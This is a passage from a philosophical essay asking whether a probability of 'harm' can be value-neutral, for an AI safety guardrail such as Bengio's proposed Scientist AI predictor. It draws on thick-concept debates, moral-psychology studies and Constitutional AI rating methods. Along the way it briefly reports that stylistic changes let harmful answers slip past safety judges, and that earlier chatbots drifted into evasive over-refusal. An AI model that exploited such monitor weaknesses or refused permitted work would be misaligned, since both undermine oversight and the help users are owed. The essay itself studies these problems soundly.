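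Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Margaret Little supports it by listing ways of being cruel, such as kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. "Causes pain" is too broad to capture what these have in common, because it also covers a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap, and the doctor is not cruel. "Causes needless pain" works better only because "needless" involves a judgment about what is worth the pain. Simon Kirchin makes a similar point about kindness. It might be cruel to keep chocolate from a child who longs for it, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder still to share it. Each new detail can reverse the verdict, and there is no obvious limit to the details that might matter.

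McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they differ in some descriptive way. Someone with unlimited time could therefore list every possible cruel act in purely descriptive terms. But the acts on the list might have nothing in common except their cruelty, and then a reader who had studied the first thousand could not work out what else belonged. Philosophers call this possibility shapelessness.

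"Harm" seems to behave in the same way. Most people would say that a guard who shaves a Sikh prisoner's head harms him, but that an army barber who gives a willing recruit the same haircut does not. Adding "against the person's will" to the description distinguishes these cases, but it also wrongly counts a nurse who cuts a protesting toddler's matted hair as harming the child. Each revision works for the cases that prompted it, and people judge whether it has worked by asking whether the outcome was bad for the person.

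Bernard Williams used the argument too, but he did not think outsiders have to adopt a community's values. An anthropologist can learn to use a word such as "chaste" correctly without admiring chastity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought she must at least "grasp imaginatively" why the people she studies admire it. Hilary Putnam agreed, and pointed out that someone who took "brave" to mean only "not afraid to risk life and limb" could not understand the difference between bravery and rashness.

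Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, distinguishes two claims: that nobody can subtract the evaluation from a thick concept and keep a complete description, and that thick concepts have no firm links to descriptive ones. The first does not imply the second. Philosophers may be unable to define knowledge in simpler terms, for instance, but whatever a person knows must still be true. Similarly, even if no description covers all harms, a predictor could be almost certain that a blow that shatters a stranger's jaw harms him.

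### Where the replies disagree

Hare rejected the second premise. He thought an outsider could learn a purely descriptive counterpart of "chaste" and extend it to new cases by noticing how they resemble old ones. McDowell's supporters answer that the resemblances are themselves evaluative. Neither side can easily use the outsider as evidence, because each predicts whether he would succeed based on its own view of whether a descriptive pattern exists.

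Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, argued that shapelessness would not refute his view, because an attitude can have many triggers. People laugh at puns, pratfalls and pompous speeches, and nobody expects these to have much else in common. The non-cognitivist can agree with McDowell that an outsider who doesn't understand the attitude can't tell which new cases belong, and can explain why, since people would be grouping the cases by that attitude.

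Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka kept the idea that thick concepts have two parts but dropped the claim that the descriptive part determines what the concept applies to. On their analysis of "distributively just", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a just distribution is good and has features that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of the term specifies only that these features concern how things are shared out, so anyone who wants to identify the just distributions has to decide whether equality, reward for effort or something else makes a distribution good.

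One could analyse "harm" along the same lines. To call something a harm would be to say that it happened to a person and that it has features, which the word's meaning doesn't specify, that make anything with them bad for whoever undergoes it. This analysis separates the description from the evaluation completely, but it doesn't help the designer. The description, "something happened to a person", applies to nearly everything, so the evaluation has to distinguish harms from other events.

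The designer's plan therefore depends on whether some description covers the same cases as "harm", not on whether the concept has separate parts. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that philosophers who deny that thick concepts have separate parts must accept both shapelessness and particularism, which is roughly the view that morality does not consist of general principles. Someone can doubt that a designer can find a descriptive substitute for "harm" without denying that the concept has separate parts, since Elstein and Hurka's analysis supports the same doubt.

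Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the best argument that a pattern must exist, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and apply the words to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. If the examples had nothing in common, people could only guess at the next case. Because acts cannot differ in cruelty without differing descriptively, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that what cruel acts have in common must be a descriptive pattern, even if nobody can put it into words.

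McDowell could reply that the learner picks up an evaluative similarity. Being hurt or left out already bothers a child who is learning the word "cruel", and this helps her see why the examples belong together. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that her feelings must also respond to something in the examples. That seems right, but we may then be able to describe the pattern only as whatever bothers creatures like her in a certain way. Their argument makes it likely that a pattern exists, but gives less reason to think anyone could find it without using the evaluation as a guide.

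### What shapelessness would prove

Another objection is that the argument may have little to do with values. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, points out that many non-evaluative words also cover cases that no one can pick out in other terms. He does not regard "painful" as evaluative, yet it is hard to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. Biologists may have the same difficulty with their concepts for bodily structures, because disabling a gene can leave an organ unchanged while removing a few cells disrupts its development. If "harm" cannot be translated into other words, this could be because most words cannot. Anyone who thinks the word is evaluative needs other evidence, such as the results of the cancellation tests.

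McDowell might welcome this generality. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. He held that even continuing a number series depends on inclinations people acquire through teaching. But nobody concludes from this that the next number is a matter of values. If "harm" differs from arithmetic in this respect, shapelessness alone does not explain why.

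Väyrynen also doubts that evaluative words are shapeless once the context is clear. An old redwood and an old bumblebee have very different ages, so nobody could learn the word "old" from a mixed list of old things. But in a conversation about redwoods, the old ones are those above a certain age. He thinks "selfish" can work the same way. Once a context settles how far people may favour their own happiness over other people's, anyone who exceeds that limit counts as selfish, and it is possible to understand the limit without using the word. Even "a good philosopher" may have a visible pattern for a hiring committee that has agreed how much clarity and originality matter.

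This is the most promising approach for someone who wants a descriptive predictor. Richens and colleagues' formula supports it, since harm can be calculated once someone supplies a utility function and a default action. But Väyrynen allows that people can dispute which standard suits a context, and with "harm" they often do. The hiring committee can apply its criteria without further argument only because it has already argued about them. A designer who fixes the standard can get a visible pattern, but makes a value judgment in choosing that standard.

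### An outsider made of text

A neural network that learned from a limited number of examples to classify new cases of harm as well as any competent speaker might not decide between these claims. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect this success, because the network must have found a pattern. McDowell never denied that some rule links descriptions to verdicts, since a complete list of them would be such a rule, but he denied that the rule had to make sense to someone who ignored the evaluation. The network's weights could encode a pattern that makes sense only as a record of what people mind.

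The network is also not much of an outsider, because its training text is full of people complaining, grieving, suing and thanking one another. This gives it at least as much evidence about their evaluations as an anthropologist gets from her informants. A stricter test would give a network only cases described without evaluative words, each labelled "harm" or "no harm". Even this would not be conclusive, because people chose the labels by judging what was bad for someone, and a network that did well might have inferred from the labels what people object to.

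Success on ordinary new cases therefore can't show whether the network has separated out the description or learned the evaluation. Cases where values have changed are more informative. Many schools once made left-handed children write with their right hands, and teachers who saw left-handedness as a defect thought they were helping. A network that had learned only how accepted examples of harm resembled one another would probably keep classifying the practice as harmless. One that had learned what people minded, and why, could predict that the verdict would change once parents stopped seeing left-handedness as a defect. That prediction would be good evidence that the network had learned the evaluation, in the sense that it could work out what follows from it.

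Someone can learn an evaluation in this sense without sharing it. Williams's anthropologist can say which conduct the villagers will call unchaste while thinking their sexual morality absurd. A predictor could likewise predict how a community will use "harm" without having any values of its own.

But a community can be wrong about what its own word covers, and Väyrynen notes that writers on shapelessness often confuse how insiders use a word with what it correctly covers. For centuries, doctors bled patients with fevers and called it treatment. A predictor of usage should predict that people in 1750 would not have called this harm, while a predictor of harm should predict that bleeding often harmed the patient. Correcting the doctors' error doesn't require changing anyone's values, because they agreed that dying was bad for their patients and were mistaken about what bleeding did.

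Other disagreements cannot be corrected in this way. Suppose a community knows exactly what pain and fear a beating causes and still holds that beating a disobedient wife does not harm her. An outsider who only tracks how the community uses the word "harm" has no grounds for saying that the community is wrong. To say so, someone has to judge what is bad for the wife.

Scientist AI is meant to predict harm itself, not just what people say about it. Bengio and colleagues can therefore hope that it will correct mistakes like the doctors', because evidence about survival bears on those. It is much less clear what evidence would correct the community's view of the beating.

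### Reporting a standard and endorsing it

Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could use words like "cruel" without making value judgments of their own. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he distinguished characterising judgments, which assess how far something meets a given standard, from appraising judgments, which express approval or disapproval of it by that standard. A vet who reports that a dog is anaemic is comparing its red blood cells with a norm, and the report does not depend on whether anaemia is a bad condition.

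In the bribery case, "the dismissal will leave the official worse off by the standard of pleasure and pain" is a characterising judgment, which a hedonist and a critic of hedonism could both accept. "The action causes harm to someone" is harder to classify, because the designer deliberately left "harm" with its ordinary meaning, and ordinary language has no equivalent of the red-cell count. If McDowell is right, one can apply the standard to new cases only by reasoning as someone who held it would. The predictor can do this without holding the standard itself, but it cannot avoid the evaluative reasoning by looking up a number.

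Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls statements of this type mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. One of her examples is "Living in East Saint Louis harms health". Census and death records can show where people live and how long they live, but what counts as good health depends partly on a normative standard. "This action causes harm" also fits the definition, although Alexandrova mostly has in mind general claims, not claims about single actions. The causal part needs evidence, and "harm" presupposes a judgment about what is bad for someone.

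She distinguishes mixed claims from more familiar ways in which values enter science, such as by affecting how much evidence a scientist demands. If a drug may cause heart attacks, fairly weak evidence can be enough to act on. Values enter the guardrail's threshold in a similar way, because whoever sets it decides how much risk to accept. Even a perfectly fair procedure for choosing the threshold would leave the question about harm just as value-laden.

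Alexandrova suggests that a follower of Nagel would rewrite mixed claims as conditionals. "The dismissal harms the official" would become "If well-being is a favourable balance of good over bad feelings, then the dismissal harms the official." She asks how scientists would choose which conception of well-being to put after the "if". She argues that they can't just use their community's conception, because its members disagree and any method of settling the disagreement is itself normative. They also can't investigate every conception, because there are too many, including ones that equate well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state.

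Alexandrova objects to scientists leaving the choice to philosophers or voters, because evaluative decisions come up throughout the research and researchers learn about values by learning about facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to think that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions did to orphans.

These are good objections to the idea that conditionals would free science from value judgments, but they do not show that a single conditional is value-laden. A predictor that reported the probability of harm under each of three stated standards would not be choosing among them, whatever the reasons for listing those three. But a guardrail has to block or allow the action, and if the three probabilities fall on different sides of its threshold, someone has to decide which one to use.

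Alexandrova recommends checking whether a mixed claim holds on all the main conceptions of well-being. If it does, scientists need not choose between them. For example, if an AI agent proposes to release nerve gas in a railway station, the release would harm people on any serious conception. It is less clear whether cutting a high salary harms someone. Alexandrova cites a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so the answer may depend on which of these a researcher measures.

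Where the choice does matter, Alexandrova wants the people affected to help make it. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of national well-being. The final list included happiness and life satisfaction along with life expectancy and education. She regards measures that survive this kind of scrutiny as procedurally objective, meaning that the people affected have had a fair chance to challenge the values behind them. A harm standard could become objective in the same sense while still containing values.

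### Value-laden claims can be true

Putnam held that fact and value are entangled, but he did not think this made value-laden statements subjective. He thought that "the king was cruel" could be objectively true, and that a historian who denied it could be mistaken. If he was right, statements about harm can be true or false even though harm is value-laden, and it can make sense to assign them probabilities.

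Putnam argued that physicists rely on value judgments when they choose between theories that fit the same data. They judge simplicity, coherence and plausibility, which he counted as values even though they concern what to believe and not how to act. If involving values were enough to make a claim subjective, physics would be subjective too. He accepted that people can usefully distinguish facts from values for particular purposes, but denied that the distinction divides all judgments into two classes, only one of which can be objective.

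Williams took a position in between. He thought claims using thick concepts could be true, and that people could know them, but only from within a particular outlook. He thought science, by contrast, had at least some chance of describing the world in a way that did not depend on anyone's perspective. Putnam and McDowell objected that science depends on a perspective too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this objection puts science in the same position as ethics without making ethical truth independent of perspective.

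Putnam's case against the inference is stronger than his case for his own view. A critic can agree that physicists rely on judgments of simplicity but object that physicists can check those judgments against successful predictions, while nobody has an equally clear check on the claim that disgrace is good for a wrongdoer. Putnam answered, following John Dewey, that people test values by living with them and listening to criticism. This is slower and less decisive than an experiment, but it has changed minds about beating children.

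The answer matters for the predictor mainly because it affects whether H, the harm event, is a determinate claim. If Putnam is right, H could be determinate, and a probability of 0.9 that the official suffers harm would then be an estimate of something real that could be too high or too low. On a strict non-cognitivist view, the evaluative part of H expresses an attitude, and that part of the estimate may have nothing to be right about. The fact that harm is value-laden does not settle which view is correct.

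### The argument against a value-neutral probability

The case against a value-neutral probability of harm can now be set out in numbered steps:

1. To say that an action harms someone is partly to say that it is bad for them.
2. No description that leaves out this evaluation covers exactly the cases that "harm" covers.
3. So nobody can settle which outcomes count as harm without a judgment about what is bad for people.
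4. The probability that an action causes harm depends on which outcomes count as harm.
5. So the probability depends on a judgment about what is bad for people.
6. A probability that depends on a value judgment is not value-neutral.
7. So no probability of harm is value-neutral.

The tests for thickness support step 1 well, and step 4 follows from the way the guardrail's probability combines a forecast with a classification. Step 2 is the most doubtful, because Hare would reject it, as would Jackson, Pettit and Smith. But the argument needs only a weaker claim, that nobody has found a descriptive equivalent of harm and that anyone who proposed one would have to test it against cases already sorted by judging what is bad for people. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by analysing samples they could identify without any view about what is good or bad, but someone looking for a descriptive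 equivalent of harm has no such samples. McLeod and colleagues' account of harm in terms of needs shows the difficulty. A critic who says that it wrongly leaves out the rich official's ruined reputation is relying on a judgment that the loss is bad for him.

Whether step 6 is true depends on what "value-neutral" means. If it means neutral in content, step 6 is true by definition, and the argument succeeds. This holds even for the nerve gas, although there the answer's dependence on a value judgment has no practical effect because every plausible judgment leads to the same answer.

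The argument does not defeat neutrality in endorsement, because step 5 makes the probability depend on a judgment about what is bad for people without requiring the predictor to endorse that judgment. Williams's anthropologist relies on the villagers' evaluations when she predicts what they will call unchaste, but she endorses none of them. A critic would have to add that a predictor cannot answer in this detached way when the question is about harm itself. That premise has some force against Scientist AI, whose guardrail relies on such a question. But it is a claim about what answering a question requires, and it does not follow from the thickness of "harm".

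A predictor can rely on the judgment that losing an income is bad for the official without being trained to prefer that he keep it, so its neutrality about consequences is unaffected.

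## Evidence on how people and models judge harm

A predictor trained on human writing has to learn what is bad for people from people's recorded verdicts, which often conflict. Two readers of the bribery case might disagree about whether sending the records harms the official because they make different forecasts, for instance if one expects a friend to hire him within a week. They might have different readings of the question, for instance if only one is using "harm" in its moralised sense. A reading is one definite interpretation of a harm predicate, which fixes the cases it applies to. They might share a reading but hold different values, as in the argument with Socrates. Or the difference might be noise, because one of them skimmed the case or would answer differently tomorrow.

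Disagreement alone is no evidence that "harm" is thick, because conflicting verdicts do not show which of these causes is at work. Meteorologists disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, and walkers disagree about whether drizzle counts as rain, but nobody thinks that "rain" contains a value judgment. Better evidence would come from people who agree on the facts and on how to read the question, but whose verdicts still vary with their values. Few studies come close to this, because most ask only for the verdict.

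### Harm in stories written to be harmless

Psychologists have tried to specify the facts by writing stories in which nobody gets hurt. In the best-known story, used by Jonathan Haidt, an adult brother and sister have consensual sex once, in secret and with two methods of contraception. According to Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla's *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, most people interviewed about the story condemned the act at once. Some then justified this by mentioning deformed children or upset relatives, although the story rules out both. When the interviewer pointed this out, they tended to withdraw these reasons but still condemned the act. Haidt and his colleagues concluded that people cited harm to justify a verdict they had already reached.

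Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein deny that such stories are harmless in the sense that matters to moral psychology. *The theory of dyadic morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. Schein and Gray treat harm as something people perceive in degrees, whatever a story's author stipulates. Their theory predicts a "dyadic loop", in which seeing harm makes people condemn an act and condemning an act makes them see harm. They therefore accept part of Haidt's explanation, but they think people see the harm immediately, without having to reason their way to it. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported that people saw victims in supposedly victimless wrongs even when they had to answer quickly.

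This definition of harm is narrower than the ordinary word in one respect and closer to victimisation, since a flood has no intentions and so could not harm a farmer. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected that an earlier version of the theory seemed to make harm part of the meaning of morality, so that no act could offend anyone morally unless they thought it caused suffering. If harm and immorality were linked by definition, a correlation between ratings of the two would not be a discovery. A critical essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology adds that Gray and his colleagues claim all morality reduces to perceived harm, but test the weaker hypothesis that harm matters a great deal to both liberals and conservatives.

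Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla ran three experiments that varied harm and taboo separately. In the first, 94 psychology students at the University of Kent each read three stories, about necrophilia, sibling incest and eating a steak grown from human cells. Each story had three versions, in which the act had no bad consequences, caused psychological harm only to the person who did it, or harmed someone else. Students rated the effect on other people from 1 (much more benefit than harm) to 9 (much more harm than benefit). Even when there were no bad consequences, the average was 6.07, about one point to the harmful side of the midpoint. Angrier students saw more harm to others, while disgust made no difference once anger was taken into account. Every story broke a taboo, so this experiment could not show that the taboo was the reason students saw harm.

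The second experiment used 194 students and a single story about a scientist, who in half the versions broke the taboo on eating human flesh. It also asked whether her action was harmful or beneficial to other people and whether it violated their rights. When the story described no harm to others, breaking the taboo raised ratings of violated rights but not of harm. The third experiment, with 95 students and more closely matched questions, found the same pattern. Ratings of violated rights averaged 3.45 out of 9 when the scientist broke the taboo and 2.56 when she did not, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The taboo had no detectable effect on ratings of harm to others.

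Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla call a violation of rights "symbolic harm", but Feinberg's distinction between setbacks and wrongs suggests another interpretation. Students who were asked only one question about other people may have used it to express disapproval, while those who were asked two may have expressed disapproval in the question about rights and judged setbacks separately. If so, some of the harm reported in the first experiment came from how students read the question, and a more exact question would have removed it. With only 95 students, though, the third experiment could easily have missed a small effect on harm.

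The facts described in a story also affected ratings much more than the taboo did. In the second experiment, ratings for violated rights were 4.73 points higher when the story said that someone else came to harm. This difference was about five times as large as the one the taboo made in the third experiment.

The evidence that people invent the harm afterwards is weaker. Some students had to remember a seven-digit number while they answered, on the theory that distraction would interfere with an effortful search for reasons but not with a quick emotional reaction. In the second experiment, the taboo raised ratings for violated rights significantly only among undistracted students, but the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.78), as Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla acknowledge. In the third experiment the difference was significant, but the paper reports the increase among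 the distracted students and then contradicts itself by concluding that it occurred only without distraction. These experiments therefore don't show whether people justify their reactions slowly, as Haidt argues, or perceive harm quickly, as Schein and Gray argue.

Readers may not believe everything that stories like these tell them. Someone who doubts that the siblings could keep their secret expects a different outcome from the one in the story, and none of the three experiments asked students what they thought would really happen. Even if all the students had believed the stories, an effect of disapproval on harm ratings could be a bias in how they applied the concept, as Bradley suspected, rather than part of what "harm" means. Similarly, people who dislike a politician may overestimate his expenses claims even though "expenses" is not an evaluative word.

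### From harm to condemnation

People find many acts disgusting but consider only some of them immoral. *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, by Schein, Ritter and Gray, reports three studies in which perceived harm accounted for much of the statistical link between disgust and condemnation, and often for all of it. This held even for violations of "purity" that were supposed to be harmless. Dyadic morality predicts this result, but so does the claim that people condemn first and rate harm to match. Analyzing ratings made at about the same time cannot establish whether the perception of harm or the condemnation came first.

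*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* reports an experiment in which participants read that sleep aids either harm or help other people. The two groups' ratings of the effect of sleep aids on others then differed by about 1.6 standard deviations, if the 556 participants were evenly divided. As the paper's title indicates, people are more likely to treat a health behaviour as a moral issue when they think it causes harm. Because the experiment varied what participants were told about harm, this result supports the half of the dyadic loop that runs from harm to condemnation. The difference in harm ratings would also be expected if harm judgments depend on forecasts, since the groups had received different information about what sleep aids do.

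People can also agree that someone will suffer and still disagree about whether causing the suffering is wrong. For *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* (2024), Kürthy and Sousa wrote two versions of each of four stories, one designed to seem unjust and the other not. They gave 888 people in the United States one version each. In one story, Mark runs a small company and decides not to renew two employees' contracts, knowing that this will distress them. In the milder version, the company is struggling to become profitable and the two are his least experienced staff. In the harsher one, the company is already thriving, the two have worked exceptionally hard, and Mark will gain only a little extra profit.

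Across the stories, 97.2 per cent of participants said that the main character could foresee the other person's suffering, but many more called the action morally wrong in the unjust version than in the other version. Kürthy and Sousa measured this effect with φ, a correlation for yes-or-no answers that is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. φ ranged from 0.29 for the story about Mark to 0.84 for one in which a boxer wins with an illegal punch. In an earlier study with 301 participants, most people saw neither injustice nor wrongdoing in stories where someone knowingly caused another person pain or distress, for example by hitting an opponent in a boxing match.

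This design separates forecasts from moral values unusually well because it includes questions about each. It provides less evidence about the word "harm". For instance, the question about Mark was whether he could foresee that the employees would feel distressed. Someone could answer yes and still deny that losing a fixed-term job harmed the employees.

In a related set of studies, summarised by SPSP, American and Greek participants rated ten wrongful acts on several qualities, including harm. Their ratings of injustice predicted their moral verdicts far better than their ratings of harm did. This is easier to explain if most people use "harm" for what happened to someone and judge the wrong separately. If they used it to mean a wrongful setback, their harm ratings should have followed their moral verdicts closely. These results conflict with Gray's, perhaps partly because people can read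 "How harmful was this?" either way.

### Who can be a victim

In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues propose that liberals and conservatives share a concern about harm but make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to it. They use the example of a marketing company's chief executive who posted a tearful photograph of himself in 2022 after laying off two employees, and ask how far such a person can be a victim. An expanded version appeared in 2026 as *Liberals and conservatives see different victims*.

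*Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026) reports on twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total, using surveys, experiments, a reaction-time test and donations to real charities. Liberals rated the environment, immigrants and racial minorities as much more vulnerable than chief executives or religious objects such as the Bible, while conservatives rated them all as about equally vulnerable. Changing people's assumptions about vulnerability in the experiments also changed their moral judgments. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, concludes that the two sides disagree about vulnerability and not about fundamental moral values.

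The studies give good evidence that assumptions about harm vary with political outlook, at least in the United States, where Womick and colleagues recruited all the participants in their earlier set of eight studies. Goya-Tocchetto's conclusion goes further than the evidence, because "vulnerable to harm" mixes several questions. One is how often immigrants suffer violence or fraud, which can be forecast, and better statistics could change people's minds about it. Another is whether a chief executive's guilt over layoffs is bad enough to count as harm, which depends on how one interprets the word. If vandals burn a Bible, a believer and an atheist could agree on everything that happened to the book and still disagree about whether there was a victim. They disagree about God and what people owe to sacred things, which is hard to describe as a difference in assumptions about risk.

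To separate these causes, a study would have to ask liberals and conservatives to estimate how often particular bad things happen, tell them the true figures and then ask about harm. Once both sides accept the same figures, any disagreement caused by different estimates should shrink, but a disagreement over whether a Bible can be a victim would not.

### Concepts that have widened

Judgments of harm also change over time. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that several of psychology's concepts for harmful things (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) had expanded since the mid-twentieth century. He found that they had come to cover new kinds of case as well as milder ones. "Abuse", for example, once referred mainly to physical and sexual mistreatment, but psychologists now also apply it to neglect and emotional cruelty.

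Haslam's claim is about the names of particular harms, not the word "harm" itself, and his original evidence came largely from how psychologists defined their terms. Such definitions can change for any of three reasons. Researchers may have learned that neglect damages children more than they had realised. They may have started to use an old word for something they had always considered bad. Or they may have come to care more about a child's emotional life. It is hard to tell these reasons apart from a history of definitions, because knowledge, usage and values all changed over the same decades.

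Comparing living people is easier, since a researcher can show them identical cases. *Concept Creepers* (McGrath and colleagues, 2019) did this to compare how broadly different people apply such concepts. Those who applied them more broadly tended to be further to the left politically and to report more concern for others. Noise would not correlate with politics like this, so the differences must reflect readings, values or beliefs about what the described events do to people. If a predictor is trained on text from several decades, that text will contain all the same differences, along with any real change in what people know.

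### Ratings of chatbot answers

AI companies began to collect harm verdicts on a large scale when they trained chatbots to avoid harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example at Anthropic, in which paid workers tried to provoke a language model into saying something harmful and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained another model to predict this score from the conversation. They warned that the scores might be poorly calibrated because workers could have personal biases about how to use the scale. If one worker gave an insult a 3 and another gave it a 1, we could not tell from the scores alone whether they had different values or one was just a harsher marker.

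Anthropic also changed the meaning of the question during the project. In earlier work, it had asked workers which of two answers was more harmless, and they often favoured evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". For the 2022 comparisons, it told them to prefer an answer that explained its objections whenever two answers were equally harmless. In the new comparisons, the measured gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions, which favoured the first model and penalised the second for being evasive. But Anthropic had also changed its supplier of workers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

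To test whether language models could recognise harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues assembled 254 conversations that two people had rated independently. They kept only those where both people had given the lowest possible score or both had given the highest. This was a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it also removed every conversation the two raters disagreed about. A model could score perfectly on the test and still predict poorly what people would say about the bribery case.

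Two later approaches to rating harm preserved disagreement among raters. Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online*, surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries. In every country, ratings rose steeply towards the worst types of content, but countries differed considerably on which types were worst. The DICES dataset (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) records who gave each rating. In one part, 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset lists their age, gender and ethnicity. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to AI-generated images. It covers 1,000 prompts and reports that demographic groups differ in the harm they see, by amounts that depend on the context.

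Many ratings of each item make it possible to estimate noise. If 123 people split evenly over a conversation, and the split is unrelated to who they are or how they rated other conversations, careless answers may explain it. If the same people repeatedly rate the same kind of joke as harmful, their ratings reflect something more stable, but their age or ethnicity is a poor guide to whether it is a value. An older rater may know from experience that a certain scam works, and so make a better forecast than a younger rater with identical values. Such datasets would be more informative if researchers also asked raters what they expected to happen and how they understood the question.

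### Models as judges of harm

Constitutional AI also replaced human harm ratings with a model's own. Bai and colleagues showed a language model two answers, asked which was less harmful, and used its probabilities to train a chatbot. Each question included one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This involves judging character as much as harm, since a rude answer can be safe. Using all sixteen principles gave more robust results than using one for every comparison, and rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to make the chatbot less accusatory. The wording of the principles therefore affected the model's judgments, although the researchers reported this as an impression, not a measurement.

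When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually gave a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent. Training on these figures made the chatbot's answers too extreme, so Bai and colleagues also limited every probability to between 40 and 60 per cent. This worked well for training, but the adjusted probabilities no longer measure how likely it is that one answer is less harmful than the other.

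More recent comparisons test systems that companies already use for moderation. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems for detecting hate speech, including general language models and specialised moderation tools. The systems gave identical sentences very different scores, especially when the sentences concerned certain social groups. One company's tool may, for example, apply a broader definition of hate speech than another's, or may just use a different scale.

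In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras and colleagues found that changing features such as the style of an answer could raise the share of harmful answers that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A recipe for a poison is equally dangerous in formal and in chatty prose, so a verdict that changes with the style reflects an error rather than different values.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli and colleagues, 2025) assigned political personas to language models and asked them to classify content as harmful or harmless. The personas hardly changed overall accuracy, but those with different ideologies differed in how readily they labelled content harmful. This design varies moral outlook while keeping the text and the underlying model fixed, which is hard to do with people. But a model told to answer as a conservative may imitate a stereotype of how conservatives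 talk. It may also change its forecasts and its reading of the question along with its values, since real conservatives and liberals differ in all three.

To separate the effects of values, factual assumptions, the meaning of "harm" and noise, an experimenter could give each persona a complete account of what happened to everyone involved, specify which meaning of "harm" to use, and repeat the question many times. Differences between repetitions would be noise, and a lasting difference between personas would be hard to attribute to anything except values. Running the experiment with people would cost more, and they would remember their earlier answers, but it would show what people themselves think is bad for someone.

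## What a Bayesian predictor does with a disputed meaning of harm

When an AI agent proposes to send the bribery records, the guardrail immediately needs a probability of harm, but the predictor learned the word "harm" from writers who used it in different ways and held different values. Bengio says the predictor should not commit to one interpretation. He told 80,000 Hours that if a statement about some kind of harm has several interpretations, the predictor will hedge by giving a probability further from 0 and 1. The guardrail will then probably reject the request.

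In the earlier Bayesian Oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues argued that spreading belief over several interpretations of a safety rule would protect an AI system from settling on a wrong one. *Safety from Honesty* turns this idea into a definition of semantic coverage. A predictor has semantic coverage for a family of questions if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading, unless the data logically rule that reading out. It expresses any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues infer that a hazardous reading, once covered, pushes the guardrail "on its own" towards withholding an answer. They assume that a finished system would have semantic coverage, and suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

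Hedging can make a guardrail more or less likely to refuse an action, because it can move the probability of harm up from 0 or down from 1. For example, if a predictor assigns a probability of 1 to an action being harmful and then gives some weight to a reading of "harm" on which the action is harmless, the probability falls and refusal becomes less likely. Whether ambiguity leads to a refusal depends on how much weight each reading gets and how the guardrail combines them.

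### Averaging over three readings

In one version of the bribery case, a newspaper will almost certainly print the records on Monday if the agent does not send them. Suppose the official is the only person in question and the predictor considers three readings of "the action causes harm to someone".

- **Any setback to interests.** Losing the job counts as harm, whatever would have happened otherwise. The probability of harm is 0.90.
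- **Worse off on balance.** Losing the job counts only if the official would otherwise have kept it. The newspaper has about a 2 per cent chance of dropping the story, so the probability is about 0.02.
- **Wrongful setback.** Losing the job counts only if it violates the official's rights. He had no right to a post that he was selling, which leaves a small chance that the regulator treats him unlawfully. The probability is 0.001.

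These figures are invented, and the calculations with them do not come from Bengio and colleagues. The ideal Bayesian answer is an average in which each reading counts in proportion to its weight. Here are the results for two predictors, A and B, that assign different weights:

| Reading | Probability of harm | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any setback to interests | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
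| Worse off on balance | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wrongful setback | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.187** | **0.016** |

With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail blocks the action under predictor A and allows it under predictor B. The two predictors agree about the regulator, the newspaper and the official, and about what follows from each reading of "harm".

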